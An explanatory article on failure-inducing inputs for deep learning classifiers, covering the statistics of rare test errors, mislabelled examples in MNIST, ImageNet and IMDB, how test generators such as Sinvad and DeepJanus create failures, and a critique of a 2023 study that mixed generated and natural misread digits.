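# Generated failure-inducing inputs and held-out data in the study of deep learning errors

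## Why an accurate model leaves few errors to study

A failure-inducing input is one for which a deep learning model's output differs from the expected output. Researchers collect such inputs to explain a model's mistakes, to repair the model and to evaluate the programs that monitor it. Some come from held-out data, which are labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. An accurate model makes few mistakes on held-out data, so researchers also use test generators, programs that make new inputs and search among them for ones the model gets wrong. But a generated failure is only useful if it resembles, in the ways that matter for its intended use, a mistake the model would make on real inputs.

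### Classifiers and held-out data

Much of this research concerns classifiers, models that give each input one label from a fixed list. A wrong label is called a misprediction. The standard small dataset is MNIST, which has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and labeled from 0 to 9. A neural network for MNIST turns the pixel values into ten scores, one per digit, and outputs the digit with the highest score. The scores can be rescaled to add up to one and used as a rough measure of confidence. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the training labels.

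Developers usually split labelled data into three sets, as Riccio and Tonella (2022) describe in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They train the network on the training set and use the validation set to choose between versions of the network, for instance to decide when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, to report the network's accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it labels correctly. MNIST comes with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

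Errors on the training set are a poor guide to how a model will perform on new inputs. A large network can fit nearly every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still fail on a new digit from the same writer. Developers therefore study errors on held-out inputs, which played no part in training. These are normally natural inputs, which somebody collected from the world and did not make or alter to cause a failure. If a developer retrains the model on its test errors to repair it, those inputs no longer count as held out, and the developer needs new ones to check the repair.

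### What a collection of errors is for

One use of failure-inducing inputs is to explain a model's errors. A heatmap can mark the pixels that most influenced a single wrong output, but a developer with many failures wants to know what they have in common. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares ways of grouping failure-inducing images by shared root cause, which requires enough failures to form groups. *An Empirical Study on Low- and High-Level Explanations of Deep Learning Misbehaviours* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) compares explanations based on raw elements of the input with explanations based on its features, and assesses how understandable they are.

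Repair also uses up errors, because developers add failing inputs, with correct labels, to the training data and retrain the network. A handful of extra digits will hardly change a network already trained on 60,000.

Having few errors also makes it hard to compare supervisors. A supervisor is a program that runs beside a model and raises an alarm when the output is likely to be wrong, so that a self-driving car, for example, can switch off the autopilot. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, compared 16 supervisors and found that the ones best at flagging ambiguous images did worse on other kinds of troublesome input. A fair comparison therefore needs many inputs of each kind. Suppose one supervisor catches 15 of 20 errors and another catches 12. Each catch rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the gap between 75% and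 60% could easily be luck. With 250 errors, the standard error drops to about three points, and the same gap would be convincing.

Estimating how often a model fails, unlike collecting failures to study, requires a representative sample, in which kinds of input appear about as often as they do in use. Testing 10,000 randomly drawn inputs improves such an estimate considerably even if none of them causes a failure, while a thousand failures found by a search program add nothing to it. In *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo write that testers must choose between a set of tests that exposes failures but does not represent actual use and a representative set that exposes few. Their method tries to avoid this choice by sampling from operational data, the inputs a model receives in use.

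### The arithmetic of rare errors

A model with accuracy *a* is expected to make *n*(1 − *a*) errors on *n* test inputs. At 99.8% accuracy, which good MNIST models reach, 10,000 test inputs give about 20 errors, an average of two per digit. The total varies by chance, mostly between 11 and 29. If each error is equally likely to fall on any of the ten digits, the probability that at least one digit has no errors is about three in four. Collecting 250 errors would take about 125,000 labelled inputs, more than the whole of MNIST.

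Training more networks reveals few new errors. Byerly, Kalganova and Dear (2020), in *No Routing Needed Between Capsules*, trained 96 closely related networks on MNIST, the best of which reached 99.83% accuracy, or 17 errors. All 96 agreed on 9,912 of the 10,000 test digits, including five that they all misclassified. They disagreed on the other 88, so between them they misclassified 93 different digits. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, leave even fewer errors. *MNIST-NET10* (2020) lists 21, 19, 17 and 13 misclassified test images for the four best at the time.

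The same 10,000 inputs give a fairly precise estimate of the accuracy. If each input is an independent draw that the model gets right with probability *a*, a single draw has variance *a*(1 − *a*), and the average of *n* draws has variance *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*. For *a* = 0.998 and *n* = 10,000, the standard error, which is the square root of that variance, is 0.045 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 99.7% to 99.9%. The estimate of the error rate is much less precise in relative terms, since its interval runs from 0.11% to 0.29%, a factor of more than two and a half. This relative precision depends almost entirely on the number of errors. As a fraction of the estimated error rate, the standard error is roughly one over the square root of that number, so it is 22% with 20 errors and 6% with 250.

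When a model makes no errors, the variance formula returns zero, which is too optimistic. Statisticians then use the "rule of three". If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* inputs in a row without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For an error-free run over 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.03%. The bound is higher for a single digit, which has fewer test images. If the test set holds 1,000 images of the digit 6 and the model gets every one right, its error rate on sixes could still be 0.3%, higher than its overall 0.2%.

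Safety targets require failure rates far below what a test set of this size can confirm. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a limit for road vehicles of one failure per 100 million driving hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from observation alone would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure.

### When the label is wrong

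When a model appears to make twenty errors, some may be correct predictions scored against wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious examples, and for most of the datasets five crowdworkers then checked each one. An example counted as a label error if fewer than three of the five said the given label applied. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The errors included 725 of the 25,000 labels in the IMDB film reviews, a standard text dataset, and 15 of the 10,000 (0.15%) in the MNIST test set.

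Fifteen wrong labels matter little for a mediocre model but a lot for an accurate one. A network that makes 100 genuine mistakes and classifies those 15 digits correctly will show 115 apparent errors, of which 13% are spurious. If it makes only five genuine mistakes, it will show 20 apparent errors, of which three quarters are spurious. Labelling more data at the same quality does not help, because the number of wrong labels grows in proportion, and 125,000 digits would contain nearly 190 of them.

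Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Bayes-TrEx* when they wanted confident failures to show people. Their MNIST classifier got 84 test digits wrong with at least 85% confidence. The researchers relabelled all 84 by hand and judged that 60 were mislabelled. That left 24 real mistakes, none of which was another digit misclassified as a 2.

Sixty is four times the count of Northcutt and colleagues, who could have missed some wrong labels because they had people check only the 100 digits their algorithm flagged. But 60 is hard to reconcile with the results of the best networks. The top network of Byerly and colleagues disagrees with 17 of the original labels. If 60 of those labels were wrong, the network must have given the same wrong label at least 43 times, on images it had not been trained on. Northcutt and colleagues found that large models can learn systematic labelling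 mistakes, but it seems more likely that many of the 60 are badly written digits whose labels a reader could dispute.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has the problem on a larger scale. Its official test labels are not public, so researchers use the validation set of 50,000 images as a test set. The 2021 crowdworkers found 2,916 wrong labels there, or 5.8%. This is a minimum, because they saw only the 5,440 images the algorithm had flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel the whole set and reported that about 12% of the labels were wrong. That figure includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of all images show objects from more than one class, so a model can correctly name an object in the image and still be marked wrong.

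Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a strong classifier made on a 20,000-image part of ImageNet for which earlier researchers had recorded all acceptable labels. A panel of five debated the difficult cases. In one, the label "taxi" looked wrong for a plain yellow car until the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up its taxis. They set aside 298 cases because the model was right, the case was unclear or the original label was wrong. Of the remaining 378, about 41%, or some 154 images, were errors that a person who knows the classes would find obvious. That is one for every six or seven classes.

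Searching for natural images on which models fail may well make wrong labels more common, since a wrong label looks exactly like a model failure. ImageNet-A consists of photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two strong models agreed and found that the shared prediction differed from the given label on 14.8% of them. For ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the corresponding figure was only 2.6%, measured against corrected labels. From the difference they estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 labels in ImageNet-A are wrong. The estimate assumes that the models behave alike on both sets, which is doubtful for images chosen to be hard, so "at least" may be too strong.

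Some inputs have no single right label. Weiss and colleagues call an input truly ambiguous if more than one class has a non-zero probability of being correct, as with a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. They distinguish this from a mislabelled input, whose given label has probability zero, and from an invalid one, to which no label applies. An "error" on an ambiguous digit is of little use for repair, because more training data cannot determine which label is right. Such digits are also too rare to test supervisors on. The researchers took the 300 MNIST test images with the most uncertain outputs, picked the 18 that looked most ambiguous to them, and found that only a few of those were clearly ambiguous.

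### Test data and data in use

Even a test set with perfect labels measures the error rate only on data like itself. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced MNIST's digits back to the people who wrote them. High school students wrote the first 5,001 test images, and 48 employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the other 4,999, which are neat and add little to the error count. The makers of MNIST had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the missing 50,000 and ran an older type of network on both parts. It misread 0.82% of the released digits and 1.08% of the reconstructed ones. The second rate is nearly a third higher even though both samples came from the same source, but part of the gap may be chance, since the first figure has an uncertainty of 0.2 percentage points.

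Error rates can be higher in real use. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), a paper on scanning Australian ballot papers, takes the best MNIST error rate at the time, 0.18%, as a lower bound on the error rate of digit recognition by computer alone. Voters do not always write inside the boxes, whereas MNIST digits are centred and scaled to a standard size.

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this is normal. The formulas above assume a random sample from the target population, meaning every image the model could receive. Nobody can list that population, so dataset makers collect images that are easy to get, from search engines or willing photographers, and these overrepresent certain places, lighting conditions and camera angles. Goldman and Tsotsos's best example of a random sample is every X-ray taken at one hospital in one year, but it works only if the images change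 little from year to year, and it covers only that hospital. They conclude that evaluating models on withheld test sets has little statistical foundation.

The argument is hard to rebut for absolute error rates in use, but it is weaker for comparisons between classifiers. Yadav and Bottou found that error rates shifted between the old MNIST test set and the recovered digits, but the ranking of classifiers stayed broadly the same. They attribute the stable ranking to testing all the classifiers on the same images.

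### Test generators and the oracle problem

A generator can produce inputs that cause errors missing from a test set. It usually starts from a seed, an existing input with a known label. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) describe the typical loop in *XMutant*. The program randomly changes meaningful properties of the input until the model fails or time runs out. One of the classifiers that Booth and colleagues examined counts shapes in computer-drawn scenes. They found no scene among 15,000 test images that it confidently and wrongly labelled as containing two cylinders, but their generator produced some.

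An older family of methods makes adversarial inputs, which the model gets wrong even though they differ only slightly, and often invisibly, from natural inputs. Riccio and Tonella consider these more relevant to security than to ordinary testing. An attacker might craft such a pattern of pixels, but it rarely occurs naturally unless the camera is broken.

Each new input comes without a label, so something has to determine the correct output, which is known as the oracle problem. Generators that draw a scene from a description can take the label from that description. Most others keep the seed's label after a small change and count any different output as a misprediction. But even ordinary changes can alter the correct label. Byerly and colleagues, who shifted and rotated digits to enlarge their training data, point out that a 7 moved too far to the left can lose part of its shape and become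 a 1, and that a 2 turned upside down looks like a badly written 5. They measured the empty margin around each digit and never shifted the digit further than that.

### Five questions about a generated failure

Whether a generated failure can replace a natural one depends on five criteria, and it may meet only some of them. A developer looking for causes needs only the first four, but anyone estimating an error rate needs all five. The examples below are invented and concern a machine that reads handwritten postcodes.

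1. Does the input belong to the task? This is domain validity, and the test is whether a person can confidently give the input one of the task's labels. A generator bends the strokes of a 4 until nothing but a tangle is left, and the machine outputs 7. No answer would have been correct.
2. Is its expected label right? This is label preservation. A generator shortens the top bar of a 7 until everyone who sees it reads a 1. The machine also outputs 1, and the generator records an error because the seed was a 7.
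3. Could it occur in use? This is realism, and a valid input may lack it. A generator fills the strokes of a 5 with a fine chequerboard. Anyone can read the 5, but no pen or scanner produces such a pattern.
4. Does it fail for the same reason as natural errors? On real envelopes, the machine misreads a 3 as an 8 when the writer nearly closes the loops. A generator finds open, tidy 3s that turn into 8s because of a speck of dirt in one corner. Dirt does occur on envelopes, and the label is correct, but a developer who cures the machine's sensitivity to specks will see the old errors continue.
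5. Does it say anything about how often the model fails? A generator turns out 500 believable sevens with a bar through the stem, and the machine misreads 400 of them, just as it misreads the barred sevens that arrive in the post. If one digit in 5,000 on real envelopes is a barred seven, these failures affect about one digit in 6,000. The 80% failure rate among the generated digits reflects what the generator was searching for, and the figure of one in 5,000 has to come from the post.

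## A study of misread digits that had only eleven natural errors

In 2023, Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella published a study of whether different explanation techniques agree about a model's errors and whether people find the explanations plausible. They needed hundreds of errors, but one of their two models made very few. To have enough errors even for an accurate model, and to make the collection more varied, they added generated failures to the natural ones. They left out errors on the training data to imitate testing on unseen inputs.

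### Two collections of 250 errors

The first model, a small network from an example for the programming library Keras, classifies MNIST digits. The researchers studied only its errors on the digit 5. It misread 11 fives in the test set, and the other 239 misread fives came from two generators. DeepJanus bends the strokes of an existing digit, and Sinvad alters the compressed code that a neural network turns into an image of a digit.

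Those 11 errors are hard to reconcile with the reported test accuracy of 99.8%. That accuracy implies roughly 20 errors on the 10,000 test images, so more than half of the errors would be fives, although only 892 of the images are fives. The comments in Debian's *mnist cnn*, an older Keras example with the same batch size and number of passes through the training data, give an accuracy of 99.25%. At that accuracy there would be 75 errors, and 11 fives among them would be unremarkable. Either this network had unusual trouble with fives or its accuracy was lower than reported.

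The second model judges whether a film review from the IMDB dataset is positive or negative. It misread 1,924 positive test reviews, so natural errors were plentiful. The researchers still added 663 reviews from a third generator, DeepHyperion, to increase diversity, and drew 250 at random from the combined 2,587. A random draw of this size contains about 186 natural errors on average, and between 173 and 199 in 95% of cases.

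| | Fives | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reported test accuracy of the model | 99.8% | 88.0% |
| Natural errors available | 11 | 1,924 |
| Generated errors available | 35 (DeepJanus), 204 (Sinvad) | 663 (DeepHyperion) |
| Natural errors among the 250 | 11 | about 186 |

### Feature maps and heatmaps

A feature map is a grid whose axes measure properties of the input that a person can understand. For the digits, the researchers used brightness (the number of light pixels), slant, and the size of any gaps between strokes. For the reviews, they counted positive words, negative words and verbs. They divided each axis into five intervals, so a map with all three features has 125 cells. An error's explanation is the cell it falls into.

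*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) had introduced these maps and the generator that fills them. People first examined inputs and named the features that seemed to matter, and the researchers then looked for measurements that matched people's ratings. The measure of gaps correlated well with ratings of how broken a digit looked (0.90), and the pixel count correlated reasonably well with ratings of boldness (0.67). The correlation for the measure of slant was weaker (0.43).

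DeepHyperion starts with an empty map. It converts some MNIST digits into curves and places each one in the cell that matches its features. Then it picks a filled cell at random, moves the control points of that digit's curves slightly and runs the classifier on the result. It stores the new digit in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a digit further from failure. Closeness to failure is measured as the classifier's confidence in the right label minus its highest confidence in any other label, and a value below zero is an error. Because the program picks cells at random instead of always continuing from the digit closest to failure, the search spreads across the map. The finished map holds the digit closest to failure found for each combination of features, but it doesn't show how common those combinations are in real handwriting.

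The other two techniques produce heatmaps. Integrated gradients starts from a blank input, such as a black image, and changes it step by step into the real one. At each step it measures how strongly each pixel or word affects the output, then adds up the results. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The regions or words with the largest weights are the explanation.

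### Do the techniques group errors alike?

Grid cells and heatmaps can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared how the techniques group the same 250 errors. Each non-empty cell in a feature map is a group. A clustering algorithm grouped similar heatmaps, using either the full heatmaps or versions reduced to two numbers each. There were 13 configurations in total, seven combinations of features and six ways of clustering heatmaps.

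Let *p*ᵢ be the share of a group's members that the other technique puts in its group *i*. The group's impurity is 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², which is zero if the other technique also keeps all the members together. If the other technique splits the group 77 to 23, one minus the impurity is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65. The similarity of two groupings is one minus the average impurity. It depends on which technique supplies the groups, so the researchers computed it both ways and kept the higher value.

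Feature maps had an average similarity of 0.65 with integrated gradients and 0.64 with LIME. Zohdinasab and colleagues consider these values relatively low and conclude that the techniques partition the errors differently. Those averages combine both tasks. Averaging the published scores by task gives 0.63 and 0.58 for the digits, and 0.68 and 0.71 for the reviews.

The scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what chance alone would produce. Slant had the highest scores of any digit feature, between 0.82 and 0.94 against every version of the heatmaps. But if nine tenths of the fives fell into a single slant cell, the score would be about 0.82 even against a random grouping. Small groups also raise the score, since a group with one member is always pure. In her doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab (2024) points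 out this effect for a related measure in another experiment, where about 40% of the filled cells held a single input.

Generated inputs can affect these scores out of proportion to their number. The average gives every cell the same weight, so a cell with two unusual generated reviews counts as much as a cell with fifty natural ones. DeepHyperion, which searches for inputs that fill empty cells, supplied about a quarter of the reviews. Generated inputs may also affect the position of the cells. In the 2021 paper, the intervals run from the lowest to the highest value observed, so one extremely slanted generated 5 would stretch the axis and squeeze the ordinary fives into fewer cells. If the 2023 study scaled its maps the same way, this stretching could explain the high scores for slant.

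### What people made of the explanations

For the survey, software engineering researchers filled in 48 questionnaires, 29 on digits and 19 on reviews. Each questionnaire showed ten errors, with three explanations for each. Respondents could select any explanation that seemed a possible reason for the mistake, or none.

Respondents selected no explanation in 28% of all answers, with 13% for the reviews and 37% for the digits. Integrated gradients was the most popular technique in both tasks, chosen in 66% of answers about reviews but only 30% of answers about digits. Its clearest success was an image of a 5 for which 23 of the 29 respondents chose it. The heatmap marked the pixels that closed the upper part of the 5 into a loop, like that of a 9. For another 5, 17 of the 29 found no explanation plausible.

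These answers measure only plausibility, so the survey could not detect a heatmap that matched what a person would guess but was wrong about what the network did.

The ten fives in the survey all came from the MNIST test set, so respondents saw ten of the 11 natural errors. The clustering comparison used 250 fives, of which 96% were generated. People's dissatisfaction therefore concerns natural errors, while the finding that the techniques sort fives differently concerns almost entirely generated ones. The mismatch is smaller for the reviews, where all ten survey examples and about three quarters of the clustered inputs were natural.

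This matters because the researchers use both halves to argue that feature maps and heatmaps are complementary. The survey partly supports that claim for natural digits. Respondents chose the feature map alone 36 times, integrated gradients alone 58 times and LIME alone 45 times, and seldom chose two together. But a majority agreed on an explanation for only two of the ten digits, so disagreement between respondents could explain part of the pattern.

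The paper's section on threats to validity lists what might undermine its results. It covers the choice of features, settings and tasks and the randomness of the algorithms, but not the share of generated inputs. Zohdinasab repeats the study in her thesis, and the list there also omits that share.

### How many of the fives were fives?

Zohdinasab and colleagues chose DeepJanus and Sinvad because both had done well at producing valid inputs with the right label in an earlier experiment. In that experiment, Riccio and Tonella had people label fives made by several generators. Of the valid images, 93% of DeepJanus's still showed a 5, but only 58% of Sinvad's did. The figure was 54% for Feature Perturbations, the other tool that draws digits with a neural network. With fewer than 100 images from each, the four-point gap between Sinvad and Feature Perturbations could easily be chance.

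If the same rates held in the 2023 study, 42% of Sinvad's 204 images (about 86) and 7% of DeepJanus's 35 (two or three) would not be fives. That makes about 88 of the 250, or 35%. In most of those cases the network's answer may well have been correct. Sampling error in Sinvad's rate alone puts the total between about 68 and 109. DeepJanus's rate has little effect on the total. Chen and colleagues, whose generator also moves the control points of a digit's curves, found that about 70% of their failures kept their label. Using that figure for DeepJanus would raise the total only to 96.

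The rates may not carry over, because Riccio and Tonella tested a different network, an old design called LeNet, and made their images in a separate run. There is one reason to expect a worse result. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), which introduced DeepJanus, found that failures generated against a good model were more often invalid than those generated against a poor one. A generator has to distort a digit further before an accurate network misreads it, and the extra distortion could also turn more fives into something else. But the 2023 researchers may have generated a better batch. Having people label the 239 generated images would have shown how many were valid, but the 2023 paper describes no such check.

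Natural errors need the same check. Crowdworkers had found 2.9% of the IMDB labels to be wrong. If that rate applied evenly, about 360 of the 12,500 test reviews labelled positive would actually be negative. A model that recognised 88% of those as negative would have nearly 320 correct answers counted as errors, about a sixth of the 1,924.

Wrong labels damage some results more than others. The clustering comparison measures whether two techniques group the same images together, which is meaningful even if some images labelled five are really threes. But for those images the techniques would be explaining correct answers, so the comparison would no longer be only about misbehaviour.

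Even the generated images that are genuine fives might fail for different reasons from the natural errors. The study clustered the 11 natural errors together with the other 239, which could have given a first indication, but the paper does not report where the natural errors ended up. If they were scattered among the generated fives, that would be weak evidence of shared causes, while separate groups would be evidence against.

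### Where more natural errors could have come from

Using all ten digits would have given about 75 natural errors at most. It would also have made the groups harder to interpret, because a 1 and an 8 differ in brightness regardless of what caused the error.

Training several networks would not have added many errors either, since even the 96 networks of Byerly and colleagues revealed few new ones. Researchers could count each network's errors separately, because two networks may misread the same image of a 5 for different reasons, but the collection would then repeat the same few images. A much less accurate network would make plenty of errors, but they might have little in common with those of an accurate one.

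The best source of natural errors had been public since 2019. QMNIST, Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of MNIST, includes the 50,000 recovered test digits. Two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, misread 0.53% and 0.51% of these digits, or about 265 and 255. The best model that Yadav and Bottou tested, an ensemble of three networks, misreads 0.32%, or about 160. With either VGG-11 or ResNet-18, the researchers could have collected 250 natural errors without a generator, provided they used all ten digits.

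There are fewer errors to draw on for fives alone. If fives are as common in the recovered digits as in the usual test set, there are about 4,500 of them, and the study's network would misread about 55 at its rate of 11 errors in 892. The true number might be 70 or 80, because those three models had error rates a quarter to a half higher on the recovered digits than on the usual ones. That is far short of 250, but enough to cluster the misread natural fives separately and compare the result with the generated ones.

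The images are reconstructions, but that seems to matter little. When Yadav and Bottou tested a version of LeNet on the usual test set and on their reconstruction of the same images, the error rates differed by 0.01 percentage points. In the training set, where they could check the alignment, about one image in 400 was off by a pixel.

However, not all additional natural errors would be useful. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes the test digits that the best models still get wrong as a few pathological cases. A larger collection would probably contain more such digits, and someone would have to pick out the illegible and mislabelled ones by hand.

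For the reviews, the researchers could have drawn all 250 errors from the 1,924 natural ones, then repeated the analysis on 250 generated errors and reported the two results side by side.

### Later studies

Two later papers handle natural and generated errors differently. Chen and colleagues discard any seed that the model initially gets wrong, so they count only generated failures. This makes their results easy to interpret but limits them to failures of that kind.

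*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) deliberately mixes natural and generated failures. Its supervisor, a program that predicts a network's errors from the activity inside it, needs many examples of failure for training. Training starts with natural errors from the validation set, then adds rotated, shifted and noisy images, and finally adds adversarial inputs. The mixture is meant to keep the supervisor from specialising in one type of failure. The evaluation uses validation sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, because, according to the paper, models make almost no errors on standard test sets. That reasoning is odd, since a validation set drawn in the same way as the test set should produce about the same error rate.

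Mixing generated and natural errors is easier to defend in training than in evaluation, where a pooled score can hide poor performance on natural errors. For example, a supervisor that catches 95% of generated errors but only half of the natural ones would still catch 93% overall on a collection with the same proportions as the 250 fives.

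## Five test generators checked by 220 people

Riccio and Tonella had 220 crowdworkers label the output of five test generators. The estimate that about a third of the 250 misread fives were not fives is based on this study. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change an image's pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change its position in a generative model's compressed space, and DeepJanus edits a description of its contents, such as the strokes of a digit. All five assume that the seed image's label still applies when the classifier's output changes.

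The differences between the families are easiest to see when each is given the same image, such as a neat 5 from MNIST that the classifier labels correctly.

### Changing pixels

Nearly all possible 28 by 28 greyscale images look like static. Pixel-changing tools keep their images meaningful by making only small changes to real ones.

DeepXplore can cover part of the image with a small patch of random pixels, brighten or darken the whole image evenly, or brighten the pixels in randomly placed squares. It uses the network's internal values to tune these changes so that they cause an error and activate as many neurons as possible. Brightening the whole image turns the black background of the 5 grey, and the digit fades into it until the classifier outputs, say, a 3. A person would normally still read a 5, but DeepXplore doesn't cap the total change, and it turned some seeds almost completely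 white or black.

DLFuzz adds noise to the seed image. For each pixel, it calculates how a small change would affect the classifier's output. It then shifts the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, taking the distance from the seed into account, and repeats. The 5 keeps its shape but becomes blurred and grainy.

### Moving through a generative model

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images resembling its training data. It builds each image from a short list of numbers called a latent vector. In an image of a digit, changing a few of those numbers changes the digit's slant or shape rather than individual pixels.

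One kind is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the latent vector, and the VAE draws the actual numbers at random from those distributions. The decoder turns the vector back into an image. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

reconstruction error + Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The first term measures how far the decoded image is from the original. The second is zero when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, so it pulls the codes of all the training images towards the same bell curve. This packs the codes together without large gaps, so a small step away from the code of a 5 usually leads to another plausible digit, though not necessarily a 5.

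The other kind is the generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns random vectors into images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. GANs often produce more realistic images than VAEs, but they are harder to train and sometimes produce only a narrow range of images. A conditional GAN also takes the desired class as input.

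*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) introduced the VAE-based tool, Sinvad. It encodes the image of the 5, adds a random number to one entry of its latent vector, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it. Sinvad repeats these steps, favouring changes that make a misprediction more likely. The lower curve of the 5 might close a little further with each change until the classifier outputs a 6. The strokes stay clean and the background black, so nothing in the image looks artificial.

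Feature Perturbations starts from a digit that a GAN generated. It alters the output of the generator's first layers, not the latent vector. These layers control large features such as the overall shape. It also keeps the altered values within the range that occurred during training, a limit that Sinvad lacks.

### Editing the strokes

Like DeepHyperion, DeepJanus converts the 5 into a chain of curves, slightly moves one of the points that shape them and redraws the digit.

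It works on pairs of images that begin as copies of the same seed. It searches for pairs of nearly identical images in which the classifier labels one correctly and the other wrongly, favouring pairs unlike those it has already found. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* shows one failure that is a 5 whose upper part has curled into a circle, so that it could also be a 9, and another that doesn't look like any digit.

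The same method works wherever a few adjustable points can describe the inputs. For a simulated self-driving car, DeepJanus moves the points that define the centre line of a road until the car leaves its lane. Validity is easier to check here, because American road design guidelines set a minimum curve radius of 47 feet at the car's speed. Of the 142 failing roads found for a well-trained driving network, 141 had tighter curves than that, compared with 173 of 229 for a poorly trained one. The researchers count this in favour of the first network, because a system passes the test if it fails only on roads that should not be built.

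### What the judges saw

Riccio and Tonella ran the tools on three tasks: reading digits from MNIST, reading digits from SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains small colour photographs of house numbers, and classifying ImageNet photographs. Each tool produced 100 failures per digit task and 20 for ImageNet, with no limit on running time. Every seed was an image of a 5 for the digit tasks and of a pizza for ImageNet. They did not run DeepJanus on ImageNet because they had no way to describe complex photographs with a few curves.

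Two crowdworkers judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or said that the image showed none. For ImageNet, they chose from four options: pizza, the class the classifier had output, another real-world object, or no real-world object. The researchers discarded every image that one judge considered valid and the other did not. Each survey contained an easy question to catch people who weren't paying attention.

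The share of real errors is the share of valid images multiplied by the share of those images that kept their label. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts behind the published percentages, so they can differ by a percentage point from the product of the rounded figures.

| Task and generator | Judges agreed on validity | Valid, of those agreed on | Label kept, of the valid | Real errors, of those agreed on | Real errors, of all generated |
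|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST, digit 5** | | | | | |
| DeepXplore | 93% | 81% | 92% | 74% | 69% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Sinvad | 96% | 100% | 58% | 58% | 56% |
| Feature Perturbations | 94% | 99% | 54% | 53% | 50% |
| DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 93% | 93% | 89% |
| **SVHN, digit 5** | | | | | |
| DeepXplore | 68% | 77% | 79% | 60% | 41% |
| DLFuzz | 73% | 96% | 50% | 48% | 35% |
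| Sinvad | 74% | 90% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| Feature Perturbations | 75% | 81% | 46% | 37% | 28% |
| DeepJanus | 76% | 61% | 9% | 5% | 4% |
| **ImageNet, pizza** | | | | | |
| DeepXplore | 100% | 90% | 94% | 85% | 85% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 50% | 60% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sinvad's result on house numbers shows why validity alone is a poor measure. Nine in ten of its images looked like house numbers, but only about one in eleven of those still showed a 5. The judges saw a clear 1 in one of them, which Sinvad had recorded as a 5 that the classifier misread. Retraining the classifier on such images with their recorded labels would teach it to call a 1 a 5.

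DeepJanus did badly on house numbers for a different reason. The researchers reused the curves designed for MNIST, so its images were black-and-white outlines without the colours and backgrounds of the photographs. The result mainly shows that the method depends on a good description of the inputs.

### Why a valid image can lose its label

The search rewards any change that lowers the classifier's confidence that the image is a 5, and turning the 5 into a 6 lowers it sharply. A classifier that works well will label the new image a 6, but the tool records a failure because the seed was a 5.

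This problem gets worse as the classifier gets better. Suppose a tool tries 10,000 valid images made from fives, of which 500 have turned into another digit, and the classifier misreads 1% of the 9,500 that are still fives, making 95 real errors. If it reads the 500 changed digits correctly, the tool records those as failures too, and only 95 of the 595 reported failures (16%) are real. With a classifier that misreads 10% of the fives, 950 of 1,450 (66%) are real. These figures are illustrative because a search doesn't try images at random, but the effect should be similar.

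This fits the earlier finding that DeepJanus produces more invalid failures against a better classifier. People saw 90 failures from each of two classifiers. They named the seed's digit in 82 failures of the classifier with 84.3% accuracy, but in only 69 failures of the one with 99.1% accuracy. Among the images they named correctly, they were much less confident about those from the better classifier. They could choose only from the ten digits, so the better classifier's other 21 failures could include illegible images as well as clear examples of another digit.

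Where the search stops also matters. DeepJanus looks for pairs of images on either side of the point where the classifier changes its answer, and images near that point often look like a mix of two digits to people too. Sinvad's developers seek such images deliberately. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) used Sinvad to search for images near the boundary between two classes and had more than 500 people evaluate 800 images. People rated Sinvad's images as more confusing than those from other techniques and took longer over them. The researchers reasonably took this as evidence that Sinvad searches among realistic images. But an image that passes for either a 4 or a 9 is what Weiss and colleagues call truly ambiguous, and it can't show that the classifier chose wrongly.

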